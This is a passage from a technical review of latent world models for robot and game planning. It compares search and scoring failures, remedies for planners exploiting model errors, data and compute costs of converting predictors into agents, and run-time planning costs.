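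The table gives the main results. JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues released. Success requires the object and the hand or pusher to both end near their goals. Wall has no object, so only the agent has to end near its goal.

| Task | World model | Tasks | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 | 5 |
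| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On Metaworld, the objective was sound. DINO-WM's cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) when the researchers applied it to the images that the plans actually produced, but only 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes. The median predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost is zero, and only 0.32 for CEM's failing choices, whose real costs were typically 2.3 times the predicted ones. The model was especially poor at predicting where the hand would stop.

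The same pattern appears in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with models trained on recordings of real robots. On practice tasks, the cost scored 0.89 and 0.97 at separating good outcomes from bad on real images, but 0.55 and 0.38 on predictions. But these tasks were so easy that a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90.

The kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task. The researchers kept PushT and its planner fixed and stored the predictor's weights with fewer bits, which makes its predictions less accurate. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22% of failures at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. Doubling the distance to the goal also raised their share, from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25.

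Some planning failures involve no exploitation. The usual Metaworld test puts the goal 100 steps away, but each plan covers only 30, so no plan can reach it. *Search or Scoring?* used shorter tasks for this reason. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the rollout, even with perfect predictions from the real simulator.

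### When more search helps

The researchers predicted that a larger search would improve real outcomes on PushT, where the search was failing, but not on Metaworld. They then gave CEM four times as many samples per round. On PushT, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks for each model. With DINO-WM, however, successes fell from 45 to 43 and the median real cost rose from 0.63 to 0.67. With JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, a change that could be due to chance. The difference between the two environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

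A larger CEM run also searches different action sequences, so a second test changed only the number of candidates. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, DINO-WM chose among stretches of recorded actions. It succeeded on 45% of tasks with one candidate, 54% with five, and 50% with thirty. The thirty candidates included a successful one in 95% of tasks, and choosing among them by the same cost, computed on real outcomes, would have solved 80%. Going from one candidate to thirty reduced success from 42% to 32% on the third of tasks where the model ranked candidates worst, but raised it from 47% to 63% on the third where it ranked them best.

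Zhang and Li also found that more search helps on PushT. A single plan with JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of episodes when CEM tried 320 candidates, and in 67.4% when it tried 9,000. The final batch contained at least one successful plan in 26.4% of episodes with the small search and 68.8% with the large one, so most of the gain came from finding good plans.

Success can peak partway through a search, so comparing only two search sizes can miss the peak. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's current plan after every round of the search. On Wall with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, CEM no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier point. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems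 they had solved, and six lost at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned from both and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, so CEM chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out recordings looked normal. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, while the same training on the original positions had little effect.

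These findings conflict with the 19 search failures that *Search or Scoring?* counted on Wall. The two studies may have used different trained copies of DINO-WM, since Terver and colleagues trained their own. If so, the conflict is more evidence that exploitation depends on the particular model.

### What gradient search does to a good critic

Gradient-based planning can exploit a model more directly. The slope of the predicted cost is the slope of the real cost plus the slope of the error:

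∇c(a) = ∇c_real(a) + ∇ε(a)

Each step therefore moves partly towards better outcomes and partly towards plans that the model scores too highly. The second effect can be large even when the model's error is small, because a small error can have a steep slope.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and real error on AntMaze, using the three-level H-JEPA model. They saved 720 situations from the simulator, ran the gradient planner for up to 90 steps in each, and executed the plans at several stages. The real error, measured as distance from the current sub-goal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first 10 to 30 steps, further optimisation lowered the predicted error without improving the plan.

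They then tested whether the same model could rank plans from other sources. In each of 300 situations, the model chose among eight plans, which all came from gradient search, from recorded action sequences that began in similar states, or from a network trained to propose actions for a given goal. A random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | Picked the best plan | Real error of the pick | Average underestimate of the error |
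|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could not rank the optimised plans at all, but it ranked the others usefully. This may be partly because the optimised plans resemble one another, which would make them hard to rank even with a good model. But their similarity wouldn't explain why the model underestimated their error so badly. The recorded actions were the easiest to rank but gave the worst results, because nobody had chosen them with the goal in mind.

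Gradients don't always make exploitation worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared each plan's predicted return with the return the agent then received. For ten-step plans, all the planners overestimated the return by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19, and the gradient-based planner overestimated it the least. For longer plans, a gradient-based planner overestimated the most, but only by a small margin.

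### Staying near recorded behaviour

A model is usually most accurate near its training data, so many remedies keep the planner's search close to that data. The simplest is to limit each action to the range in the recordings, as Assran and colleagues did for their robot arm. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) instead moves the actions back into an allowed range after the optimisation. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, limiting the actions raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but reduced it from 64% to 61% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range. The search had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, which limits on single actions cannot prevent.

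Recorded sequences can guide the search more closely. *Search or Scoring?* retrieved segments of demonstrations that began and ended with the hand or pusher in roughly the right places, and used them in two ways. The warm start included 100 of these segments in CEM's first 300 candidates. Averaging executed the mean of the 30 closest segments without using the model.

| Task | World model | Warm start | Average of 30 recordings |
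|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 80 | 44 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 79 | 44 |
| Wall (64 tasks) | DINO-WM | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld (168 tasks) | DINO-WM | 100 | 127 |
| Metaworld (168 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (90 tasks) | DINO-WM | 77 | 88 |
| RoboCasa (90 tasks) | V-JEPA 2-AC | 77 | 88 |

The warm start beat averaging where the search had been failing, but did worse where the model's scores had been wrong. On Metaworld, using the model to choose among the same 30 recordings solved only 84 or 87 tasks, fewer than averaging did. Averaging failed on Wall because the recordings pass through the door at different times, and their mean rarely reaches it. When the researchers reduced DINO-WM's precision on PushT, the warm start's successes fell from 86 at full precision to 44 at five bits and none at three. Averaging stayed at 53 because it doesn't use the model.

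This remedy needs many relevant demonstrations, and averaging must also be given the position where the hand should finish. Without that information, averaging solved 13 Metaworld tasks instead of 127. A search that starts from good data can still move away from it. *Skill-JEPA* proves a limit on the model's error for a planner's first candidates when they resemble the training data, but the limit no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining them.

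### Learned proposals and short searches

Liu and colleagues used their findings to design a planner that uses the model mainly to compare plans. They trained a network on recorded action sequences, treating the state each sequence reached as its goal. Given a new state and goal, the network generates a batch of plans. The planner improves each plan with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original, and executes the plan that the unchanged world model scores best.

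On AntMaze, the original gradient planner succeeded 67.6% of the time, averaged over three trained models. Choosing among proposals without gradient steps succeeded 78.7% of the time, and adding five steps raised this to 89.1%, with far less computation than the original planner. In a separate test on one model, success was 84.0% with no steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. A few gradient steps therefore helped before errors in the gradients accumulated.

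The world model's contribution varied by task. On AntMaze, executing a single proposal without comparing alternatives succeeded only 44.7% of the time. On Cube, a single proposal always succeeded, so the proposal network alone was a sufficient policy. On PushT, the complete method reached 57.3% with a two-level model and 22.7% with a three-level one, compared with 43.3% and 9.3% for gradient search. Good proposals can't add behaviour that is missing from the recordings, or fix a model that doesn't score good proposals above bad ones.

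### Ensembles and pessimism

Another way to reduce exploitation is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. *World Models* describes two early methods. PETS plans with rollouts from several networks, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u the uncertainty and λ the degree of caution. Suppose one of five models wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for moving the cart to −2, and the others correctly predict 0. The predictions average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If u is this standard deviation and λ is 1, the adjusted reward is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the false reward no longer attracts the planner. But if all five models learned the same mistake from the same data, they would agree on a reward of 1 and the penalty would be zero.

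The Wall data contained such a shared mistake, and an ensemble of five predictors raised success there only from 39% to 61%. The result also depends on which models the ensemble combines and how. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* combined saved versions of a model from different points in its training, which led to better choices than using the same amount of computation on one version.

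An ensemble of world models doesn't fix a badly chosen or badly learned objective. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) planned through five dynamics models with a scorer trained on comparisons between outcomes. Searching harder reduced the real return from 377 to 255 on a simulated running task and from 842 to 650 on opening a drawer. With the same five models and a perfect scorer, searching hard beat the policy the agent had copied from recordings.

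Pessimism also has drawbacks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that common forms of it amount to planning for a set of possible worlds, with extra weight on the bad ones. A set that is too small may leave out the real world, while one that is too large makes the planner avoid unfamiliar actions that would have worked.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

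Tian and colleagues tried several detectors for rejecting exploitative plans before the robot executed them, including measures of how far the predicted outcome lay from the training data, but none worked reliably. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best detector that used only the predictions reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The search had selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like success, so those outcomes also looked normal.

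A method called a round-trip check worked better. A small network learns from real recordings to infer how much the agent moved between two successive latent states. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises any plan whose actions don't match the inferred movement. For example, it penalises a plan whose actions add up to 10 units if the predicted states look like the result of a 5-unit movement. The network infers only the sum of each block of five actions, because many different sequences of actions can lead from the first state to the second.

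The check raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, without retraining the world model. On Wall with JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success from 56% to 94%. It did not significantly help any planner that rarely lost solutions it had already found, and on PushT with JEPA-WM success fell from 67% to 52%. Before adding the check, engineers therefore need to execute a planner's plans at several stages of the search to see whether it loses solutions. The check also works better when movements add up than when forces interact. On Reacher, the jointed arm, it raised success only from 37% to 41%.

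Further training can correct the model itself. *Search or Scoring?* trained two copies of each model further, each on six kitchen demonstrations, and tested each copy only on demonstrations it had not seen. CEM's successes on RoboCasa rose from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA 2-AC.

### What replanning can repair

Frequent replanning doesn't prevent exploitation, but it limits how long the robot follows a bad plan. Zhang and Li measured the effect with JEPA-WM by comparing a single 30-step plan with a planner that searched again after every five steps. On PointMaze, replanning raised success from 61.8% to 89.6% with the small search and from 77.1% to 91.0% with the large one. On PushT with the large search, it made almost no difference (67.4% against 68.1%). When both planners had the same total amount of search on PushT, a thorough search at the start helped more than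 fresh observations, with the single plan succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52.

Replanning can also hide exploitation when only final success rates are considered. In the standard Wall test, which stops each search after ten rounds, CEM's first plan solved 54% of problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. With the round-trip check, the two figures were 66% and 89%, so the check hardly changed the final result. But on Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even when the agent replanned.

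Replanning from a new image corrects the planner's starting point but not the model's mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that an agent can pass through a wall, the agent can replan at the wall and try to pass through it again. Replanning also comes too late when the first action can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass or a web agent submits an order.

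## How much data, engineering and training the conversion takes

Building a predictor and converting it into an agent require separate resources, and one step can require thousands of times more than the other. The first step includes everything needed to forecast. The conversion then adds recordings with actions, further training, an objective and a planner.

V-JEPA 2 took a lot of computation to train. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 years on a single graphics processor, though in practice many processors share the work. They cut this 8.4-fold, to about seven years, by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training. A team that downloads the trained encoder doesn't need to repeat this training.

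The last three of the five systems in the table had no earlier predictor to convert, so all their data, engineering and training are listed under the later headings. The description of DINO-WM's data comes from Maes and colleagues, and the size of its predictor comes from *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Data before conversion | Data with actions | Parameters trained | Training | Objective supplied | Planner |
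|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours from one type of robot arm | 300 million | 94,500 steps; hardware and time unpublished | One to three goal images per task | Attached |
| DINO-WM | About 124 million images | 20,000 recordings for PushT | About 20 million | 10 passes through the data in tests by Maes and colleagues | One goal image | Attached |
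| LeWorldModel | None | 10,000 to 20,000 recordings per simulated task | 15 million | A few hours on one graphics processor | One goal image | Attached |
| Dreamer 4 | None | 2,541 hours of Minecraft | 2 billion | 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips | Rewards for 20 tasks, from logged events | Attached for imagined practice, after imitation had shaped the network |
| MuZero | None | 20 billion frames of its own play per Atari game | All its networks | A separate run for each game | Game score or result | Co-trained |

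MuZero's 20 billion frames for each Atari game amount to about 93,000 hours, or more than ten years, of continuous play. LeWorldModel needs by far the fewest resources, but each trained copy covers only one simulated task. Its PushT recordings average 196 steps, and the model predicts five steps at a time, so it learned from about 784,000 transitions. At four frames a second, V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours contain at most about 890,000 transitions. LeWorldModel, a small model trained from scratch, therefore used nearly as many transitions to learn about one block on a flat surface as V-JEPA 2-AC used to learn about a real arm. That suggests starting with a good encoder saves a lot of data, although neither figure is the minimum that would have worked.

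### What the 0.006% ratio measures

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from 62 hours of robot data, about 0.006% of the 1,000,000 hours of video used to train its encoder.

The ratio compares the sizes of the two collections, but the amounts of video processed in training differed much less. Each of the 94,500 steps used 256 four-second clips, so the new predictor processed about 27,000 hours of robot video and saw each recorded hour roughly 430 times. By the same count, the encoder processed about 980,000 hours in pretraining, including still images repeated to make clips. The conversion therefore processed nearly 3% as much video as pretraining. That is still a small share, but the training run was substantial even though robot data was scarce.

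The ratio also rests on the assumption that the conversion needed a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues did not run the robot with an encoder that lacked this pretraining, so their trials don't measure what the video contributed. Terver and colleagues later got better plans from DINO's still-image encoders than from V-JEPA's video encoders. A planner evidently needs a good description of the scene, but pretraining on a million hours of video may be neither the only nor the best way to get one.

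More video doesn't guarantee an easier conversion. Assran and colleagues also converted a 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model that had learned from 20 million hours of video. They started from Nvidia's published code for adding actions, then lowered the learning rate, removed one form of random noise from the training and increased another. In the second laboratory, the robot using Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials, grasped a box in 20%, and never grasped a cup or completed a pick-and-place task, while with V-JEPA 2-AC it completed most of its pick-and-place trials. Some unknown part of the gap arose because Cosmos was slower, so its planner tried only a tenth as many candidates.

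### Dreamer 4 with few action labels

Hafner and colleagues tested how much of a video collection needs action labels. They trained versions of Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video and supplied the players' actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those hours. For the remaining hours, the model received a placeholder instead of the actions.

Each version then predicted the next 16 frames of unseen recordings from the preceding 320 frames and the real actions. Hafner and colleagues compared the predictions with the real frames using two standard measures of image similarity. PSNR is based on the error in each pixel, and SSIM is based on local patterns of light and contrast. They scaled both measures so that 0% is the score of the model trained without actions and 100% is the score of the model trained with all of them.

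| Hours with actions | Share of the video | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |

The result is more impressive because the labelled hours were the first in the collection, so they covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have.

A second experiment tested whether the model could apply actions in places where its training video had no action labels. Minecraft has an ordinary world of forests and oceans, and two others, the Nether and the End, that look very different. The model was trained on video of all three but received actions only for the ordinary world. In the Nether and the End, it achieved 76% of the PSNR gain and 80% of the SSIM gain that full labels gave. A model trained without any video of the Nether predicted it poorly, so the unlabelled video contributed to the result.

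This is the best evidence in these papers that passive video can supply most of what an action-conditioned model needs. But 16 frames of Minecraft last 0.8 seconds, and a planner needs predictions that stay accurate for much longer. The keys and mouse also do the same things in all three worlds, so the model had to recognise familiar movements in new scenery, which is easier than learning to control a different body.

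The scores also measure only the predicted images. The agent that found diamonds relied on all 2,541 hours of actions for its starting policy and on logged events for its rewards. A team with 100 hours of action-labelled data might therefore get a good simulator but still lack the data for a good starting policy.

### A hundred times more robot data

For RoboJEPA, released in October 2026, Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections containing 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about 108 times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC used. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of a frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. They chose this newer encoder because the predictor did not improve reliably with scale on V-JEPA 2's features. More robot data might therefore not have improved V-JEPA 2-AC much.

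On a real robot arm, the planner received one picture of the finished task. Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action policies that received written instructions.

| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
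| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA was better than the policies at grasping and lifting but worse at pick-and-place. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training instructions. They present the policies as context, not as a fair baseline, because the training and the form of the goal differed.

The 27% for pick-and-place is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's average of 80% with a cup and 65% with a box, but V-JEPA 2-AC was given three pictures to follow. The two-level planner described earlier reached 70% and 60% from a single picture, with about 130 hours of robot data. Objects and procedures differed between these studies, so the results can't be used to rank the systems. They suggest, though, that dividing a task into shorter stages can help more than a very large increase in data.

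Zholus and colleagues also used a simulated kitchen to measure how much training each ability took. The last column converts their figures into time on one processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible sustained rate for the kind of processor used to train V-JEPA 2.

| Ability | Training computation at which it appeared | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | About 10²⁰ operations | 12 days |
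| Move while holding an object | About 3 × 10²⁰ | 5 weeks |
| Reach around an obstacle | About 10²¹ | 4 months |
| Push an object towards a target | About 10²² | 3 years |

The amount of training the conversion takes therefore depends heavily on the task. Pushing an object took about 100 times as much training as moving an empty hand, with the same encoder and recordings. The largest training run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, or about 30 years at this rate. That is roughly four times the estimate for V-JEPA 2's encoder, so at this scale the conversion can take more compute than training the predictor it starts from.

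Size and data were not enough for the harder tasks. With two-step rollouts in training, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, larger models were often no better at reaching around the obstacle, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When Zholus and colleagues used ten-step rollouts and sharper images in the last phase of training, success rose steadily with computation. On the real arm, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident after grasping the object and dropped it.

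The gains from more computation are already shrinking. Zholus and colleagues fitted the prediction error L to the formula

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the training computation, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are constants. With their values for real-robot recordings, raising C from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ lowers the error from about 0.29 to 0.26. Raising it from 10²² to 10²³ lowers it only from about 0.23 to 0.22, close to the limit of 0.218. They fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger ones well. They conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data. The limit isn't a law of nature, since the longer training rollouts lowered it.

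### Tuning the training

The totals for data and computation leave out the runs that engineers make to find settings that work. PLDM, a world model for planning from recordings without rewards, can require many such runs. Like LeWorldModel, it learns its encoder and predictor together from images and actions. Its training objective has seven terms, and engineers have to choose the relative weights of six of them. Trying every combination of ten values for each weight would take a million training runs.

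According to Maes and colleagues, PLDM's developers tuned its weights extensively for each environment and dataset, so the published settings may not suit a new environment or dataset. For their PLDM baseline, Maes and colleagues tested 256 combinations of weights on PushT and used the best one for all their tasks. LeWorldModel has only one weight that matters, and repeatedly halving the range would narrow ten values to one in about four runs. Its success rate on PushT was also 18 percentage points higher than PLDM's.

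LeWorldModel is easier to tune, but it still depends on good recordings. On TwoRoom, the simplest task, PLDM and DINO-WM both beat it. Maes and colleagues suspect that the recordings are too uniform for LeWorldModel's extra loss, which spreads the latent states over many dimensions when the task has only two. All three methods can learn from clumsy or aimless behaviour, as long as it is varied enough.

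### Work around the robot

Using a robot takes engineering work that training totals don't include. The V-JEPA 2-AC team found a camera position manually and relied on a low-level controller, software that turns a requested movement of the robot's hand into motor commands. The controller finished each movement of a few centimetres before the planner continued. The world model therefore didn't have to learn how motors, joints and friction produce that movement, but a group without a suitable controller would have to build one first.

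The goal images also take work. To make them for RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues staged the result before the robot attempted it, running the arm through a preprogrammed movement and placing the object in its grip by hand. This is reasonable in a test of planning, but in a warehouse where every parcel is different, someone would have to stage each task first, which would defeat the purpose of using a robot.

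A new type of robot needs its own action data, because the same command has different effects on different bodies. RoboJEPA's 23 data collections use 26 action formats, along with different cameras, frame rates and controllers. The model has a separate input layer for each format, and the rest of the network is shared. Engineers also had to group the processors by number of cameras (one or two) and resolution (low or high), and adjust the amount of data per group so that the fast groups were not held up by the slow ones.

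A robot outside the 26 formats has no input layer of its own, so its owner would have to train one on recordings from that robot. The shared network may reduce the hours this takes. Zholus and colleagues tested it on two platforms that were both in the training data, so their results don't show how many hours a new robot would need.

### Starting from published models

Outside groups can now skip much of this work because Zholus and colleagues released all their trained models and the code for training them and running them on a robot. A laboratory with the same type of arm, one camera to its left and another on its wrist could, in principle, start planning without any training. It would still have to set up the cameras and controller, make goal images and have enough processors to run the search.

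A group that wants to repeat the V-JEPA 2-AC conversion can download the encoder and the robot recordings, and has to train only the 300-million-parameter predictor. The recordings are free to download, but people had to operate the arms for every hour of them, and a group with an unusual machine would have to make its own recordings. For simulated tasks, LeWorldModel's code and one graphics processor are enough if the group has a simulator and a program that can generate thousands of useful recordings.

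Published code also needs checking. V-JEPA 2-AC's robots worked despite the bug that Terver and colleagues later found, so another group could have copied the mistake without noticing. Even official conversion code may need changes, as Nvidia's code for Cosmos did.

### How far the low costs extend

In all five systems in the table, the model learned the effects of actions from the same body or game in which the agent later acted. No team built its agent just by adding a planner to a passive video forecaster. V-JEPA 2-AC comes closest, but it kept only the encoder and needed a new predictor. The low figures therefore support only the claim that a working planner may need just tens of hours of new data, given a good encoder, relevant recordings with actions and a goal someone can photograph.

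Language models are the main exception. RAP and WebDreamer converted them using prompts and a search program, with some help such as RAP's list of legal moves. These two systems are a better guide than the robot systems to what it takes to convert a predictor that answers questions in words.

The evidence doesn't show that 62 hours would be enough for a different robot, or for a task with several stages and no intermediate goals. It also doesn't show that conversion always gets easier as predictors improve, since Cosmos was trained on far more video than V-JEPA 2 but made a worse agent. Published figures probably understate the resources needed, because papers of this kind rarely report how many months the engineers spent, and a team whose conversion failed has less reason to publish.

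## What planning costs at run time, and how the cost is reduced

Engineers train a world model once, but a planner that searches has to repeat its work for every decision. The natural unit for this work is the model step, a single use of the world model to predict the next state. For searches like CEM,

model steps per decision = candidates per round × rounds of refinement × horizon

The cart's planner tries nine sequences of two actions in one round, which takes 9 × 1 × 2 = 18 model steps. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) does the same calculation for LeWorldModel. Its standard search draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and looks five model steps ahead, so one search takes 45,000 model steps. Each step covers five small movements, so the plan contains 25 movements. Tree search can take far fewer model steps. MuZero adds one node per simulation, so its 800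 simulations per move in Go take about 800 model steps, however deep the tree grows.

The formula gives the total amount of computation, but running time also depends on how much of it a processor can do in parallel. All 300 candidates in a round can run at the same time. The rounds themselves have to run in order, because each one samples around the best candidates from the previous round, and so do the steps of a rollout, because each starts from the state before it. LeWorldModel's search therefore has 30 × 5 = 150 sequential steps, and adding processors doesn't reduce that number.

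### Sixteen seconds or four minutes

The V-JEPA 2-AC team tried two models on a real robot arm, and the comparison shows how much planning time depends on the model. Both planners ran ten rounds of CEM with a one-step horizon on the same type of graphics processor.

| Model | Candidates per round | Model steps per action | Time per action | Time per model step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 | 8,000 | 16 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
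| Cosmos | 80 | 800 | 4 minutes | 300 milliseconds |

V-JEPA 2-AC chose each action 15 times faster than Cosmos while evaluating ten times as many candidates, so it was 150 times faster per candidate. This is partly because Cosmos is more than 20 times larger than V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. Cosmos also needs several passes to clean up each prediction, as Dreamer 4 does, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC makes each prediction in one pass.

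Planning the 18 actions allowed in a pick-and-place trial takes just under 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Each action lasts a quarter of a second in the training recordings, so 18 actions amount to 4.5 seconds of movement. To match the speed of the people who made the recordings, planning would have to be 64 times faster with V-JEPA 2-AC and 960 times faster with Cosmos. The trials still worked because a cup on a table doesn't move while the robot waits.

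### Smaller latent states

The most direct way to speed up planning is to reduce the computation in each model step. LeWorldModel represents each image with one list of numbers, whereas DINO-WM uses one per patch. Maes and colleagues report that this gives the predictor about 200 times fewer pieces of input to process, and they measured planning up to 48 times faster. The speed-up is smaller than 200 times probably because graphics processors handle very small computations inefficiently.

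When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did much better on PushT and on Cube. Without that limit the picture is mixed. Sun, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *INTACT*, collected the published success rates:

| Task | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 74% | 96% |
| Cube | 86% | 74% |
| Reacher | 79% | 86% |
| TwoRoom | 100% | 87% |

The averages are within about a point of each other, so the compact state reduces overall performance only slightly on these four tasks. It can reduce performance much more on others, such as the SLIM task, where LeWorldModel's encoder failed to track small objects.

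Another way to reduce planning time is to avoid predicting each rollout one step at a time. A variant called Fast-LeWM predicts the results of the first action, the first two actions, the first three and so on all at once. Sun and colleagues report that this cut planning time on TwoRoom from 54.4 to 28.3 seconds with the same number of candidates.

### Replacing the search with a network

Amortised planning goes further and trains a network to give in one pass the actions that search would otherwise have to find. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the published LeWorldModel, using the recordings that had trained it:

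1. Take a latent state zₜ from a recording, along with the action aₜ that followed.
2. Pick a random number of steps h, from 1 to 50, and treat the state h steps later as the goal.
3. Train a network f to output aₜ when it receives zₜ, zₜ₊ₕ and h.

The loss is ‖f(zₜ, zₜ₊ₕ, h) − aₜ‖². A recording of the cart moving from 0 to 1 to 2 gives three training examples: 0 to 1 in one step, 0 to 2 in two steps, and 1 to 2 in one step. The correct action in each example is +1.

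At run time the agent encodes the camera image, passes the encoding and the goal through the network, executes the resulting action and repeats. It uses LeWorldModel's encoder but never its predictor. The network is a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It has about 1.5 million parameters and trains in about 20 minutes per task on one graphics processor.

| Task (200 episodes) | Network | CEM |
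|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| PushT | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% |

A single search took about 3,000 times as long as a single pass of the network, but each search supplied 25 movements. Averaged over all the movements in an episode, the network therefore took 100 to 130 times less time than the search. The speedup for whole episodes was smaller because the simulator also takes time. Episodes ran 33 to 40 times faster on TwoRoom and PushT, and only 8 or 9 times faster on Reacher.

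The fast imitation network probably beats the more thorough CEM search largely because it gets more frequent feedback. In an episode of 50 movements, the network received 50 new images, while CEM searched twice and executed 25 movements after each search without a new image. On TwoRoom, the network's outputs explained only about 20% of the variation in the recorded actions, yet it reached every goal, presumably because its actions pointed roughly the right way and it could correct the next one. Giving CEM a new image after every movement would require 25 times as much planning computation, so using less computation per decision can improve accuracy as well as speed by making frequent feedback practical.

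Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network to infer the action between two successive states, then used it to follow a straight line through latent space from the start to the goal. The network inferred actions almost perfectly, but planning was poor, with 34% of goals reached on TwoRoom, because the points on that line need not correspond to anything the agent can do. The difficult part is finding a route the agent can follow, and the successful network avoids this problem by learning only from routes that were taken before.

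Sun and colleagues credit the success to LeWorldModel's smooth latent space, but they did not test the method on a less regular one, so this is still a hypothesis. The quality of the training does matter. When they trained the world model and the network for only one pass each through the data, the method still reached 99% on TwoRoom but fell to 9% on PushT.

PushT was also the hard case in the original tests. The network's success rate fell from 94.0% for goals 5 steps away to 70.0% for goals 50 steps away. Nguyen and colleagues tried CEM with 12 budgets. On PushT, the best budget reached 90%, above the network's 84.2%, but took 35 times as long. On the other three tasks, CEM didn't match the network at any budget. Gradient descent took only about twice as long as the network, but it succeeded in between 2.5% and 32.0% of episodes.

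### Training the shortcut with the model

INTACT, the system that Sun and colleagues built, trains the action network and the world model together. The network's main input is the difference between two latent states, and it learns from two kinds of difference with the same weights:

- m_local = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, the change that the recorded action really produced
- m_goal = z_g − zₜ, the change still needed to reach a later state in the recording

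In both cases the network has to give a high probability to the recorded action, which is a block of five movements. Only m_goal is available when the agent acts, since the next state hasn't happened yet, but learning from m_local still helps. In a version where four tasks shared one encoder, the average success rate was 80.6% after training on m_goal alone and 89.4% after training on both.

With a separate model for each task, INTACT averaged 95.3% without search, while CEM averaged 80.9% with the same world models. The network took 2.9 to 5.5 milliseconds per decision, and a full CEM search took 1.48 seconds, about 300 times as long. These times exclude the camera and the robot.

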